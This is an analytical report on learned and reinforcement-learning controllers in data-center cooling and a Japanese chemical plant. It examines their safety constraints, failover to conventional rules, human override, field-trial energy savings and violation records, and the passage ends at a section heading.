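Most of this is supervisory control, and the fast loops underneath still hold the setpoints. The division isn't exact, because the settings that Evans and colleagues list also include pump speeds and bypass valve positions.

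A bad command that passes the checks could stay in force for five minutes, until the next decision. In the earlier example of a hall with a water store, five minutes is at most a seventh of the time margin at a load of 1 MW, but most of the margin at 5 MW. These are worst cases, because a poor setting usually reduces cooling rather than stopping it.

### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms meant to keep the system within bounds. They act at different times, and only some of them would still work if the learned model were wrong.

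| Mechanism | Failure it addresses | When it acts | Does it depend on the learned model being right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | The model has too little evidence about an action | Before the command | Yes |
| Two-layer verification | A command breaks a known limit | Before the command | The cloud check may; the local check need not |
| Constant communication | The link between cloud and plant fails | Between commands | No |
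| Continuous monitoring | The plant breaks a limit despite the earlier checks | After the command | No |
| Automatic failover | The learned controller would otherwise stay in charge after a violation | After the command | No |
| Smooth transfer | The switch itself jolts the plant | After the command | No |
| Rules and heuristics | The plant needs a controller once the learned one is off | After the command | No |
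| Human override | Something goes wrong that the software misses | At any time | No |

Uncertainty estimation is the only mechanism that rests entirely on the model. It removes actions whose effects the model can't predict with confidence.

Two-layer verification checks each command against two lists of limits, one that the operators define in the cloud software and one in the local control system. The local check can catch a command that a software fault has corrupted on the way. Neither check can catch a danger that nobody thought to list. Software can check a pump-speed limit with certainty, but it can check a limit on the server hall's temperature an hour from now only by predicting that temperature. Gamble and Gao don't say how many of their limits require a prediction.

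When the model runs in the cloud, a failed link may leave the plant on its last settings, which are fine until the weather or the computers' load changes. Constant communication addresses this weakness. In the design by Gao and colleagues, the local controller switches to default control if it receives no message for a set time.

Continuous monitoring measures what the plant actually does, so it works even when a prediction is wrong. But it can detect a violation only after it has happened. Because water and metal change temperature slowly, a temperature may keep rising for a while after the system has corrected the setting. The alarm limit therefore has to be some distance below the temperature at which computers shut down.

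Automatic failover moves the plant to a "neutral state", which Gamble and Gao don't define. It could mean the conventional rules, which would respond to a heat wave, or a set of fixed settings, which would have to be cautious enough to handle one without adjustment.

Smooth transfer from the learned controller to the rules prevents a sudden change in the plant's settings. If the learned controller is running three towers slowly and the rules call for two towers and another chiller, making all the changes at once could disturb the water flow. But a gradual transfer also keeps the learned controller's settings in place for longer, and those settings may be the problem.

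Rules and heuristics then run the plant, as they did before. They work without the learned model, but someone has to update them as the plant's equipment changes.

Operators can leave AI control whenever they choose, and their commands take priority over the system's. The value of this override depends on whether they can recognize a bad command. *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (Structured Cabling News, 2018) reports that during a tornado watch in the Midwest, the system changed a cooling plant's settings in a way that operators found counterintuitive. On closer scrutiny, the settings turned out to be right for saving energy in those conditions. An odd-looking command may therefore be a mistake or an improvement, and operators may need time to find out which.

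These eight mechanisms provide three kinds of protection: checks before a command, an automatic response after it, and a person who can step in. Monitoring, failover, smooth transfer and the backup rules are not independent layers, because they are four stages of the automatic response, which never begins if the monitoring misses a violation. The list doesn't include safeguards built into the equipment, such as the chiller's freezing cut-out, which works the same way whether a person, a rule or a neural network chose the setpoint.

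### Operators' limits and the model's confidence

Operators, who know the plant, set limits on the available actions, and these limits stay fixed whatever the model predicts. The model's own confidence also narrows the set of actions.

Gamble and Gao don't explain how the 2018 system calculates confidence. The patent by Evans and colleagues suggests one way, which is to measure how much predictions vary across an ensemble of networks. Suppose five networks predict that action A will use 100, 101, 99, 100 and 100 kW, and that action B will use 90, 115, 80, 105 and 95 kW. B has the lower average, at 97 kW against 100. But the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 12 kW for B and less than 1 kW for A. If the software adds the standard deviation to the average as a penalty, B's score becomes about 109 and A's about 101, so the software picks A.

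This works well when the networks disagree because they were trained on little relevant data, but badly when they share an error. If a temperature sensor has read 2 °C too low for a year, every network has learned from the same false readings, and their predictions may agree closely but be wrong.

A limit on the setpoint would still hold in that case. A limit on the measured temperature might not help, because the monitoring software would rely on the same faulty sensor. In Perrow's terms, the sensor would be a common-mode connection between the controller and its safeguard. The range check that Gao and colleagues describe would catch a reading of 200 °C but probably not one that was off by 2 °C, so a second sensor would help more than a more confident model.

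Google also deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating envelope than the plant could have used. A narrower envelope reduces the harm that the worst permitted command can do and keeps the model more often in conditions for which it has data. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some energy savings in exchange for safety and reliability, and they planned to widen the envelope as the technology matured.

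### How much energy did it save?

Google's two best-known figures, 40% and 30%, measure different things. The 40% figure is how much the 2016 advisory system reduced the energy used for cooling at one live data center, compared with the same data center when the machine-learning recommendations were switched off.

Switching a system on and off at the same site is a sensible test because the building and equipment stay the same. On the typical test day that Evans and Gao show, PUE drops when the recommendations are turned on and jumps back when they are turned off. But they don't say how many days the tests lasted. They also describe the result both as "up to 40 percent" and as a reduction the system achieved consistently, which are different claims.

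The effect on the whole building was much smaller. Evans and Gao report that the 40% saving in cooling energy reduced PUE overhead by 15%. They don't give the site's PUE. If it was 1.12, Google's average in 2013, the change would have lowered it to about 1.10 and cut the building's total energy use by about 1.6%, which is still a lot of electricity for a large data center.

Google measured the performance of direct control in kilowatts per ton, the power the cooling plant draws for each ton of cooling it delivers. A ton is a rate of heat removal, about 3.5 kW. A 30% improvement would take a plant from 0.5 kW per ton to 0.35. This measure accounts for changes in the amount of heat but not in the weather.

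Gamble and Gao report a 12% improvement when direct control began and about 30% after nine months. The baseline was historical performance before AI control, a weaker comparison than the on-off one of 2016. Operators had already been using the advisory system, and Gamble and Gao don't say whether the baseline included periods when they did. If it did, the 30% came on top of some earlier savings.

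They attribute the rise in savings from 12% to 30% to more data, and their chart shows the number of training examples growing from about 12 million to more than 80 million as savings rose. That may be right, but the seasons were changing too. The chart runs from September to July, so the later results include a winter and a spring, and cold weather gives a cooling plant more ways to save energy. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google operator and an inventor on the 2017 patent application, said the system had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) also reports that savings grew in later trials in commercial buildings, and it lists more data, software fixes and autumn weather as possible causes.

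The drop from 40% to 30% doesn't mean that direct control worked less well than advice, because the two figures use different measures and baselines, and the 30% figure covers several data centers operating within narrower limits.

### Was it reinforcement learning?

News reports have often called the system reinforcement learning. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI*, for instance, describes a process of trial and error. The accuracy of that description matters because trial and error on a live cooling plant would be worrying.

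Gamble and Gao don't use the term "reinforcement learning". They describe networks that predict the results of possible actions and software that picks the best one, which could equally be a form of model-predictive control. In their patent, Gao and colleagues write only that the network "may be trained using reinforcement learning", wording that keeps a patent broad. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, does not count Google's data-center cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source establishes it.

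In a paper that Rawat discusses at length, Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe trials of reinforcement learning in commercial buildings. They call their core algorithm "similar to the one used" in Google's data centers and cite the 2018 announcement. In the trials, neural networks learned from operating records to predict energy use and violations of limits. The software chose actions based on those predictions, and engineers retrained the networks every day on the results. This method fits the usual definition of reinforcement learning.

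The 2018 system therefore probably used reinforcement learning, although the word "similar" leaves some doubt. The evidence is much weaker for the 2016 system, which Evans and Gao describe as networks trained on historical data to make predictions.

For safety, the label matters less than whether the controller explores, meaning that it tries uncertain actions to learn from them. The algorithm that Luo and colleagues used in their trials explored occasionally, within its constraints. The patent by Evans and colleagues also allows for exploration: instead of penalizing actions for which the networks' predictions differ, the software can favor them. Gamble and Gao write that their system eliminates low-confidence actions, which suggests little or no exploration, but they don't rule it out.

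### What Google has not published

In 2016, Evans and Gao promised a publication explaining how they had done it. The two patent documents and the paper by Luo and colleagues explain much about the method but contain no operating record for Google's data centers.

Google does not appear to have published how often the system has failed over to its neutral state, how often operators have switched it off, or how many times it has violated constraints. Luo and colleagues did, however, report how well their system kept to its limits in one of their commercial-building trials. The 2018 announcement mentions "multiple" data centers without giving a number, and the number can't be worked out from the training data. One site produces about 105,000 five-minute snapshots a year, so 80 million examples would take a single site about 760 years. Google must therefore have counted something other than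 whole-plant snapshots, or combined many sites and years.

The missing numbers would show how much the safeguards contributed to the safety record. A system could run for eight years without an accident whether it failed over every week or never did. Weekly failovers would mean the record was due mostly to the fallback, while if there were none, it might be due mostly to the model or its narrow operating limits.

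The most recent account of the system's status, in Data Centre Magazine (2026), describes a reinforcement-learning system whose deployment across Google's global fleet began in 2016. But Evans and Gao reported a test at one live data center that year, with plans for a wider rollout. The magazine also misreports their 15% reduction in PUE overhead as a 15% improvement in PUE itself. From a starting point of 1.12, that would give a PUE of about 0.95, which is impossible because PUE cannot be lower than 1. The article gives no newer results, so it is weak evidence that the system now runs across the fleet.

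Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 for 2025. Its energy overhead has therefore fallen by about a quarter since 2013, from 12% of the computers' energy use to 9%. Direct control may have contributed, but so could newer buildings and better equipment, and the average can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show whether Google widened the controller's operating envelope as planned, so the limits may now be quite different from those of 2018.

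## How well do the constraints hold in published field trials?

Google does not appear to have published its violation figures, but researchers have published several field trials of similar controllers, and some of the papers describe the limits, faults and violations in detail.

### Three hours of exploration on a server floor

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of a learned controller on a Google server floor. Dozens of air handlers cool the floor, each with a fan and a chilled-water valve. The controller set the fan speeds and valve positions itself every 30 seconds, replacing the PID loops. The system that Gamble and Gao describe mostly chose setpoints for such loops instead.

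The model is a linear formula. It predicts temperatures and air pressures 30 seconds ahead from the readings and commands of the previous two and a half minutes, the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water. To collect data for it, the researchers let the software explore for three hours. At each step, every fan and valve moved by a random amount:

next command = present command + random step, cut off at the ends of the allowed range

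For example, a fan might be allowed to run at 40% to 90% of full speed and change by at most 5 percentage points at a time. From 88%, the random step could give any speed from 83% to 93%, but the software would cap it at 90%. The researchers based the safe range on the plant's past operation. They limited the step size because large changes may wear out the hardware.

Both limits are action constraints, so the software can enforce them exactly. The aisle temperature had no comparable limit. Once the model was ready, the controller looked for commands that minimized a weighted sum of running costs and squared distances from the target temperature and pressure. A plan that allowed overheating would have a higher sum, but the controller could still choose it.

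A reviewer of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* asked whether the researchers monitored temperatures at critical points during exploration or relied only on the step limit. The paper mentions no temperature at which exploration would have stopped. The reviewer also asked about failed sensors. The controller uses the median of each small group of sensors, so a single broken one has little effect. But the median can also hide a real hot spot. If five sensors read 23, 23, 24, 24 and 31 °C, the median is 24 °C even if the 31 °C reading is correct.

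The researchers ran the controller for one day with the same temperature targets as the PID loops and compared it with a week of PID control. The controller cost 6% less to run. A version that directly regulated the cold-aisle temperature cost about 9% less, which Lazic and colleagues call a potential saving because a precise figure would need longer experiments.

The learned controller cost about 12% more than the old loops, by its own measure of cost, when the incoming water was at 20.5 °C or below and the servers were at no more than 70% of their maximum load. With warmer water and a heavier load, it cost about 31% less. The researchers suggest that a mixture of linear models, each suited to different conditions, might work better than a single model.

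This trial provides little evidence about violations because its cost comparison uses only readings close to the targets, about 74% of the data for each controller. The excluded readings are the ones that matter most for safety. The PID loops also held the temperature closer to its target than the learned controller did.

### Choosing among 100,000 actions

Luo and colleagues give a much fuller account of their limits. They worked with Trane, which supplies building management systems, and tested their controller on a university's chiller plant and in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. For three months at each site, they alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's conventional rules. They discarded the first two hours after each change and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

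The learned controller used 9% less energy than the old rules at one site and 13% less at the other. The comparison is a stronger test than Google's comparison with past performance, because both controllers ran in roughly the same weather. Engineers had tuned the old rules beforehand, so the savings might be larger at a plant with poorly tuned rules.

The savings were greatest when the weather was cool and the load was low, almost the reverse of what Lazic and colleagues found. Luo and colleagues suggest that a controller has few choices when chillers run near maximum capacity. The controller in Lazic and colleagues' trial adjusted fans and valves on Google's server floor rather than running chillers, so there is no reason to expect the same pattern. A result from one season or one part of a cooling system may therefore not hold for another.

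Every five minutes, the software generates about 100,000 candidate actions, each a combination of 12 settings such as chiller setpoints, water flow and the number of pumps. It excludes any combination that breaks one of 59 action constraints, so its command always satisfies them all.

The 24 observation constraints require predictions. Ten neural networks estimate how much energy each action would use and how close it would bring each constrained reading to its limit over the next 15 minutes. If the limit is a maximum, the software rejects an action when

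m + s > limit

where m is the average of the ten predictions and s is their standard deviation. Among the actions that remain, the software picks the one with the lowest energy score, which is again the average plus one standard deviation.

Here is an invented example with three actions and a water-temperature limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C).

| Action | Predicted highest temperature | Average plus one standard deviation | Predicted power | Result |
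|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.6 ± 0.2 °F | 44.8 °F | 310 ± 5 kW | Passes; score 315 |
| B | 44.4 ± 0.8 °F | 45.2 °F | 290 ± 10 kW | Rejected |
| C | 43.9 ± 0.3 °F | 44.2 °F | 305 ± 15 kW | Passes; score 320 |

B has a lower average temperature than A and would use the least power, but the software rejects it because the networks' predictions for it differ too much. The software picks A over C for a similar reason.

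If the true errors followed a bell curve with these spreads, A would have about a 2% chance of exceeding 45 °F and B about a 23% chance. An action exactly at the cutoff would have a 16% chance. The rule therefore allows some risk even when the networks' uncertainty estimates are accurate. Requiring a margin of two standard deviations would lower that risk to about 2% but would also rule out more of the efficient actions. Luo and colleagues write that the plants could tolerate a small amount of violation.

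The software explores in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times in a full day. When it explores, it picks at random from the actions that passed, favoring those with low predicted energy use and, unlike in its other decisions, a large spread in that prediction. It would be more likely to pick C than A, because the engineers would learn more from trying C. B would still be excluded. Uncertainty about a limit always counts against an action, even during exploration.

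### When ten networks make the same mistake

Networks that agree can still share an error, as in the earlier example of the faulty temperature sensor. Luo and colleagues' ten networks have the same design and learn from the same records. They differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training data, so a gap in the records affects all of them.

Luo and colleagues began their trials with less than a year of records from the old control rules, which had kept many settings the same throughout. A network could therefore predict the plant's behavior well from the weather and the load alone, and the early models' predictions often did not depend on the control actions at all.

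If the old rules had always set the chiller to 44 °F, all ten networks might predict a water temperature of 44.5 ± 0.1 °F whether the next setpoint was 44 °F or 50 °F. Both actions would pass the 45 °F check, but the 50 °F setpoint would break the limit. Testing the networks on more of the same records would not reveal the fault, because those records contain no 50 °F setpoints.

A model built from past records can also get cause and effect wrong. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of hotel cooling that predicted each room's temperature from similar moments in the past. An ordinary controller opens the chilled-water valve when a room is hot, so open valves and hot rooms occur together in the records. For some rooms, the model reproduced this correlation instead of the valve's cooling effect. Such a model could lead a controller to close the valve when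 the room needs cooling.

Luo and colleagues discovered the problem themselves by testing the networks against engineers' knowledge of chillers. They took a recorded moment, changed one setting and checked how the prediction changed. At a load of about 200 tons, for example, two chillers should use more energy than one, while at 800 tons they should use less. They compiled a few dozen such relationships, and a new model's combined score on them became the main basis for deciding whether to put it into service.

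The engineers also reduced the number of sensor readings the networks used from 176 to 50, but the networks still did not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use. The engineers finally discarded the data recorded under the old rules, although there was about ten times as much of it, and trained the networks only on data from days when the learned controller was in charge.

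Lazic and colleagues had found a similar result on the server floor. They fitted one model to three hours of exploration data and a second to a week of PID records, which was 56 times as much data. The second model kept temperatures and pressures further from their targets than the first and cost more to run.

Trying unusual commands on a working plant gives the best data on what a command does, but it is also what a cautious operator would most like to avoid. Tight action constraints make these experiments safer but less informative.

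### Limits that conflict, and limits nobody wrote down

A controller that respects every listed limit can still be unsafe if the list is incomplete. The managers of the two sites could recognize a problem when they saw one, but they had never had to write down in advance, as inequalities, everything that could be wrong. The researchers, Trane and the managers needed many discussions to produce the list of 83 constraints.

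Some of these constraints conflicted, so the software sometimes eliminated every candidate action during the trials, and the engineers had to work out which constraints were responsible. As an invented example, one rule might require at least 1,200 gallons a minute through each running chiller, another might cap the total flow at 3,000, and a third might require three chillers on hot days. Each rule is sensible on its own, but three chillers need at least 3,600 gallons a minute, so no action satisfies all three rules on a hot day.

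Trane and the researchers found other limits that were too strict by comparing the learned controller's decisions with those of the old rule-based controller. Several times, the old controller had taken an action that the constraints did not allow the learned controller to take, and they then relaxed those constraints.

Both methods find limits that are too strict. A controller with no permitted action stops, and someone investigates. A missing limit does not stop the controller, which may save more energy than it should, so the fault is found only if someone notices the odd behavior or its consequences. The faults that the engineers found in their constraints are therefore probably not representative of all the faults present.

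A limit can also fail even when it is on the list. When the researchers first reviewed the data with Trane, they found stuck sensors, impossible readings, and sensors that used different units from the constants in the constraints. If a limit is 45 °F and the sensor reports in Celsius, water at 50 °F is above the limit but will read as 10 and appear to be far below it. The researchers turned what they had learned at the first site into a checklist for the second.

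The engineers wrote conventional rules for one important decision, how many chillers to run, and left the networks to choose the other settings. To avoid wear, a chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours. Turning one off was therefore safe only if the others would provide enough cooling for that long, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

### How often did the plants break their limits?

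Luo and colleagues report that the learned controller satisfied the observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Their chart shows averages over one of the two trials.

This comparison is useful evidence because few developers publish one. It suggests that the learned controller did not get its savings just by breaking more limits. But the old rules are an easy standard to match, because the engineers wrote the constraints for the learned controller and nobody had designed the old rules to satisfy them. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them until Trane and the researchers changed them. Changing a limit also changes the violation rate, even if the plant behaves as before.

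A violation rate doesn't show how serious the violations were. Suppose two controllers each exceed a 45 °F limit 1% of the time. If one reaches 45.2 °F and the other reaches 55 °F, only the second is likely to leave people uncomfortable. The largest and longest violations would be more informative about safety than the average, but Luo and colleagues don't report them.

The plants sometimes violated the observation constraints, which relied on predictions. An hour of slightly warm air is tolerable in an office or shop, but a plant where one brief violation could cause an explosion would need a safeguard that doesn't depend on prediction.

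### Returning control to the old rules

The old rules ran each site by default. The learned controller could send recommendations, but the building management system accepted them only after an operator turned on a switch. That system also ran its own safety checks and could change a command before passing it to the equipment.

Control returned to the old rules automatically if a constraint violation exceeded the tolerable amount, or if the learned controller produced no action because of a software fault or conflicting constraints. The researchers and Trane could also each turn the learned controller off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. In every case, someone at Trane had to turn it back on by hand.

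It is sensible that the controller can lose its authority without anyone's approval but needs approval to regain it. This prevents a fault from making the plant alternate between two controllers, and it gives someone a reason to investigate what happened.

The conflicting constraints were therefore less dangerous than they sound, because when no allowed action was left, control returned to the rules that had run the plant before. The plant was less protected against a missing or mistaken limit, because the automatic check looked only for violations of listed constraints. In that case, the plant depended on its own safety checks or on someone becoming uncomfortable enough to intervene.

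Luo and colleagues mention that the system sometimes took control away from the learned controller, and that this helped them find faults in the data, but they don't say how often it happened. The sites also made dozens of planned changes between controllers because they alternated them daily. This is good evidence that the transfer works in ordinary conditions, but it doesn't test a transfer during a fault.

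Rawat describes the trials as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Later data-center trials ran longer, and their developers report that the constraints held better.

### A year of trials in a Chinese data center

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned controller in two server rooms of a commercial data center in China between January and December 2024. The rooms held servers for a large video-sharing website. Every five minutes, the controller directly set the fan speed and valve opening of up to 11 cooling units.

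Offline reinforcement learning fits a policy entirely to past records, so the controller doesn't have to experiment on the plant. Zhan and colleagues had 15 to 20 months of records for each room, but these came from PID control, the kind of data that Lazic and colleagues and Luo and colleagues struggled with. They dealt with the data's narrow range partly by penalizing the policy for straying from recorded actions. They also used a model with some physics built in. It links each cooling unit to the sensors near it and checks each prediction backward in time, using a second network that should be able to reverse the predicted change and recover the room's starting state. A poor match suggests that the prediction is unreliable, so training steers the policy away from actions that lead to poor matches.

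The target was to keep the cold aisles below 25 °C. During training, the reward included a penalty for temperature T that was proportional to

ln(1 + e^(T − 25))

The penalty is about 0.05 at 22 °C, 0.7 at 25 °C and 2.1 at 27 °C. It begins below the temperature limit and rises by roughly one unit per degree above it. Like any penalty in a reward, it doesn't rule out overheating.

The other safeguards concerned the deployment. The researchers tested candidate policies on past data and inspected their recommendations before letting one control anything. The data center's operator let the researchers control only four units per room at first, then six, and finally all the units. In the early stages, the remaining units stayed on PID and could probably have made up for some mistakes.

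The researchers also smoothed each command by averaging it with the previous four. If the policy's output jumped from a steady 40% fan speed to 80%, the fan would go to 48%, then 56%, 64%, 72% and 80%, reaching the new speed 20 minutes after the first change. Smoothing reduces the effect of a single bad output, but it also delays a correct response to an emergency. In the earlier example of a 5 MW hall, the stored water lasted only seven minutes.

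Zhan and colleagues report a total of more than 2,000 hours of operation without a violation of the temperature limit or any other safety or operational constraint. They also report that the cooling units inside the rooms used 14% to 21% less energy, a figure that excludes the chillers that supply their water. In one room, the units' consumption fell from about 4.4% of the servers' energy use to 3.4%. The researchers saw no noticeable change in the temperature of the incoming water or the speed of the pumps that supplied it.

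Zero violations is a better result than Luo and colleagues reported, but the two trials are hard to compare. PID control also kept temperatures below 25 °C during a 14-day test in one of the rooms, so the limit may have been easy to meet. The learned controller's 14-day test involved only four units. The tests of full control with detailed energy figures lasted 24 hours in one room and about 55 hours in the other, so there is the least evidence for full control, which also has the least backup.

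The researchers ran a harder test in a small room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where they lowered the temperature limit to 22 °C. They ran their method and six others for six hours each at three levels of load. Their method never broke the limit. Two of the other learning methods used less energy but broke it too much to be acceptable.

They then made the temperature penalty five and ten times as strong. The temperature stayed below the limit in every run, and energy use hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the method needs little tuning. It may also mean that the policy kept the room cool by staying close to what PID had done, and not because of the penalty. If so, the result might not carry over to a plant whose old controller was less cautious.

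### Meta's simulator

Meta let its controller explore in a simulator. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021 in one of the company's data-center regions. The buildings use outside air, cooled with evaporating water when necessary. The controller adjusted only the airflow setpoint, which determines how fast the supply fans run. The limits on air temperature and humidity stayed fixed.

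The simulator calculates temperatures and energy use from the building's geometry, materials and equipment. Training can include weather that the building has not yet experienced. But the simulator can't reproduce a sensor fault or a blocked duct that its developers left out, so Meta's claim that this training covers "all possible scenarios" is too strong. Zhan and colleagues avoided simulators because accurate ones are hard to build and still differ from the real plant.

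Over a couple of years, the pilot cut supply-fan energy use by an average of 20% and water use by 4%. Meta writes that temperatures "never went out of spec" and shows a temperature chart, but doesn't say how many hours or sensors the statement covers. The permitted air temperature range is also wide, from 18 to 30 °C. The controller had a fairly easy task because it adjusted only one setpoint and had a wide range to stay within. Both design choices are also good safeguards.

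In 2024, Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centers. Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) describes the method as no longer an experiment, but repeats the pilot's savings figures. Whether the controller violates its constraints matters more as use widens, because it will meet unusual weather and faulty equipment more often across many buildings than in one.

Other operators also report results mainly as energy saved. Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) credits AI controls with saving 900 MWh a year at a data center in Frankfurt. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator could achieve. Violation figures have the same problem. Never exceeding 25 °C is weaker evidence that a controller can hold that limit in a room that PID keeps at 22 °C than in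 one that often reaches 24.5 °C.

### Testing without handing over control

The hotel controller that Ali and colleagues built runs in shadow mode on 104 cooling units. It calculates and records a valve position every five minutes, while the existing system still runs the building. The controller's errors therefore can't affect the building, but the trial also can't show how the rooms would have responded to its valve positions. Ali and colleagues state that they have not yet established any real effect on comfort or energy use.

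The safeguards were built in advance, and none involve learning. A valve may move by at most 10 percentage points per command, measured from its last actual position, whichever controller put it there. This also makes the transfer between controllers smoother. Like the averaging in China, the limit slows the response, so a closed valve needs about 45 minutes to open fully.

The software can promote the controller from shadow mode after at least five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, and it removes the controller from active control if the measured rate reaches 60%. Those thresholds seem very loose. If the rate is the share of five-minute periods in which a room is outside its limits, a controller could leave guests uncomfortable half the time without being removed automatically. An operator would presumably step in long before the rate reached 60%, probably after guests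 complained.

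## What have learned controllers been allowed to run in chemical plants?

Nearly all public information about learned controllers in working chemical plants comes from the companies that sell or use them. The most detailed account is of the distillation column in Japan, where a controller from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of plant control systems, has been in use since 2022.

Researchers have considered reinforcement learning for chemical process control since at least the early 2000s, when Bertsekas, in *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, surveyed reinforcement-learning methods related to model-predictive control (MPC) for chemical processes. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) explains that reinforcement learning is attractive because it does most of the computing beforehand, on past records or in a simulator, so the finished policy needs very little computing to turn a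 state into an action. MPC, by contrast, solves an optimization problem at every step, and if the model includes random disturbances, that problem often becomes too large to solve in time.

Unlike MPC, which checks each new plan against the plant's limits, a trained policy outputs an action without this check, so engineers have to enforce the limits separately.

Yokogawa and its customer JSR claimed in 2022 that their software was the first to directly change a "manipulated variable", such as a valve's position, in a working chemical plant. They didn't count software that advises an operator or chooses setpoints for PID loops.

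### Two valves that people moved by hand

The column is at Yokkaichi, in a plant that belonged to JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials, part of the Japanese energy group ENEOS. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points.

Staff there want a steady liquid level in the column, because fluctuations can spoil the product. They also want to heat the column with as much waste heat as possible, because the alternative, steam, costs money. These aims can conflict, because in a column like this extra heat boils off more liquid and tends to lower the level, while too little heat lets it rise. Rain or snow can upset the balance by suddenly cooling the air. Perrow classed chemical plants as complex systems because of connections like this use of waste heat.

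The plant already used PID loops and MPC, but staff had tried and failed to automate two of the column's valves with conventional methods. Operators adjusted both valves about every 15 minutes, day and night, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. That article reports a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage.

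Yokogawa (2022) blames the failure on general weaknesses of the older methods, such as PID's difficulty with several disturbances at once. Yokogawa sells an alternative, so it has a reason to stress those weaknesses. Sakura says more narrowly that his team looked for a task that still needed frequent manual work and did not want to replace automatic control that already worked well.

The 15-minute interval also matters for safety. This controller replaced a person adjusting valves by hand, not a fast PID loop, so the process must normally have been slow enough for someone to notice a poor command and correct it. Yokogawa also has faster uses in mind. One of its vice presidents told Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023) that the technology supports control cycles as short as 0.01 seconds, which is far too fast for anyone to review each command.

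### How the algorithm learns

The controller uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018.

Dynamic policy programming is a cautious way of improving a policy. Like other reinforcement learning, it looks for the policy with the highest expected value:

V(s) = the highest achievable average of r + γ × V(s′)

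Here s is the present state, r is the reward for the next action, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Early in training, the estimates of V rest on few samples and may be badly wrong. The algorithm therefore penalizes a new policy for differing from the old one. It measures the difference with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

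D = sum over all actions of p_new × ln(p_new / p_old)

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of choosing an action before and after the update. In simplified form, the penalty leads to this rule:

p_new is proportional to p_old × e^(η × Q)

where Q is the estimated value of the action, and η controls how far a single update can go.

Suppose a policy gives each of five valve moves a 20% chance, and new data suggest that one move is worth one unit more than the others. A greedy algorithm would then choose that move every time. With η = 1, the cautious rule raises its probability to about 40%, and two more rounds of the same evidence would raise it to 83%. If the first estimate was a fluke, later data can correct it before the policy has changed much.

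The kernel is a formula that measures how similar two situations are. It lets the software apply what it learned at liquid levels of 28% and 30% to a level of 29%, for which it has no data. Comparing every new situation with every recorded one becomes slow when there are many sensors, so *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) uses a faster approximation called Fast-food.

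"Factorial" refers to splitting the choice of action into a separate choice for each valve. With five possible moves per valve, two valves have 25 combinations, but 12 valves have about 244 million. With separate choices, the software has only 60 options to score for 12 valves. However, separate choices can't fully account for cases where the best move for one valve depends on what another valve is doing at the same moment.

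The 2020 paper tested its version of the algorithm on a simulated vinyl acetate plant. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) describes such a plant as having eight sections and recycling two of its raw materials. In the 2019 paper's experiment, reinforcement learning responded to a change in ethylene feed pressure but could change only the setpoint of one PID controller. This is more cautious than the arrangement at Yokkaichi, because the PID loop still moves the valve.

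### Thirty tries with a water tank

*Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes the most detailed public experiment on real equipment. The experiment tested the parent algorithm, which lacks the factorial part, on three water tanks stacked one above another. A pump sends water to the top tank, which drains through the middle tank into the bottom one. The software had to keep the bottom tank 30% full by adjusting a single valve at the top. This is hard to do by hand because the bottom tank responds late.

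Every two seconds, the software read the three levels, two flows and the valve's position. It could then leave the valve alone or move it by 1 or 3 percentage points in either direction. The reward was

R = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)

which is 3 at the target and falls to 2 when the level is 10 points too high or too low. Each trial began with an empty bottom tank and lasted 200 steps. The software updated its policy after every trial, and the 30 trials took about four hours.

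The software learned to hold the level steadily with four readings of the sensors per step but not with one, probably because several readings show whether the water is rising or falling. With four readings, it settled within 5% of the target in 82 seconds, while a PID controller took 208 seconds and overshot.

The learned controller's advantage is smaller than those times suggest. After settling, PID held an average level of 29.96%, almost exactly on target, while the learned controller averaged 31.36%. Takami and colleagues also tuned the PID loop with a classic method from 1942 that tends to cause overshoot, so more careful tuning might have reduced that advantage. The experiment does show that the algorithm can learn on real equipment from a few tries.

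In Hydrocarbon Processing's *AI’s use in chemical plant operations* (2022), Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of the inventors of FKDPP, also says the algorithm needs about 30 learning trials. He credits this to the knowledge of plant control that Yokogawa built into it. But the 30 trials probably don't include setup. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, which uses the simulated vinyl acetate plant to test a method that needs less tuning, notes that engineers spend much of their time tuning such an algorithm's parameters by trial and error.

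### From the simulator to the column

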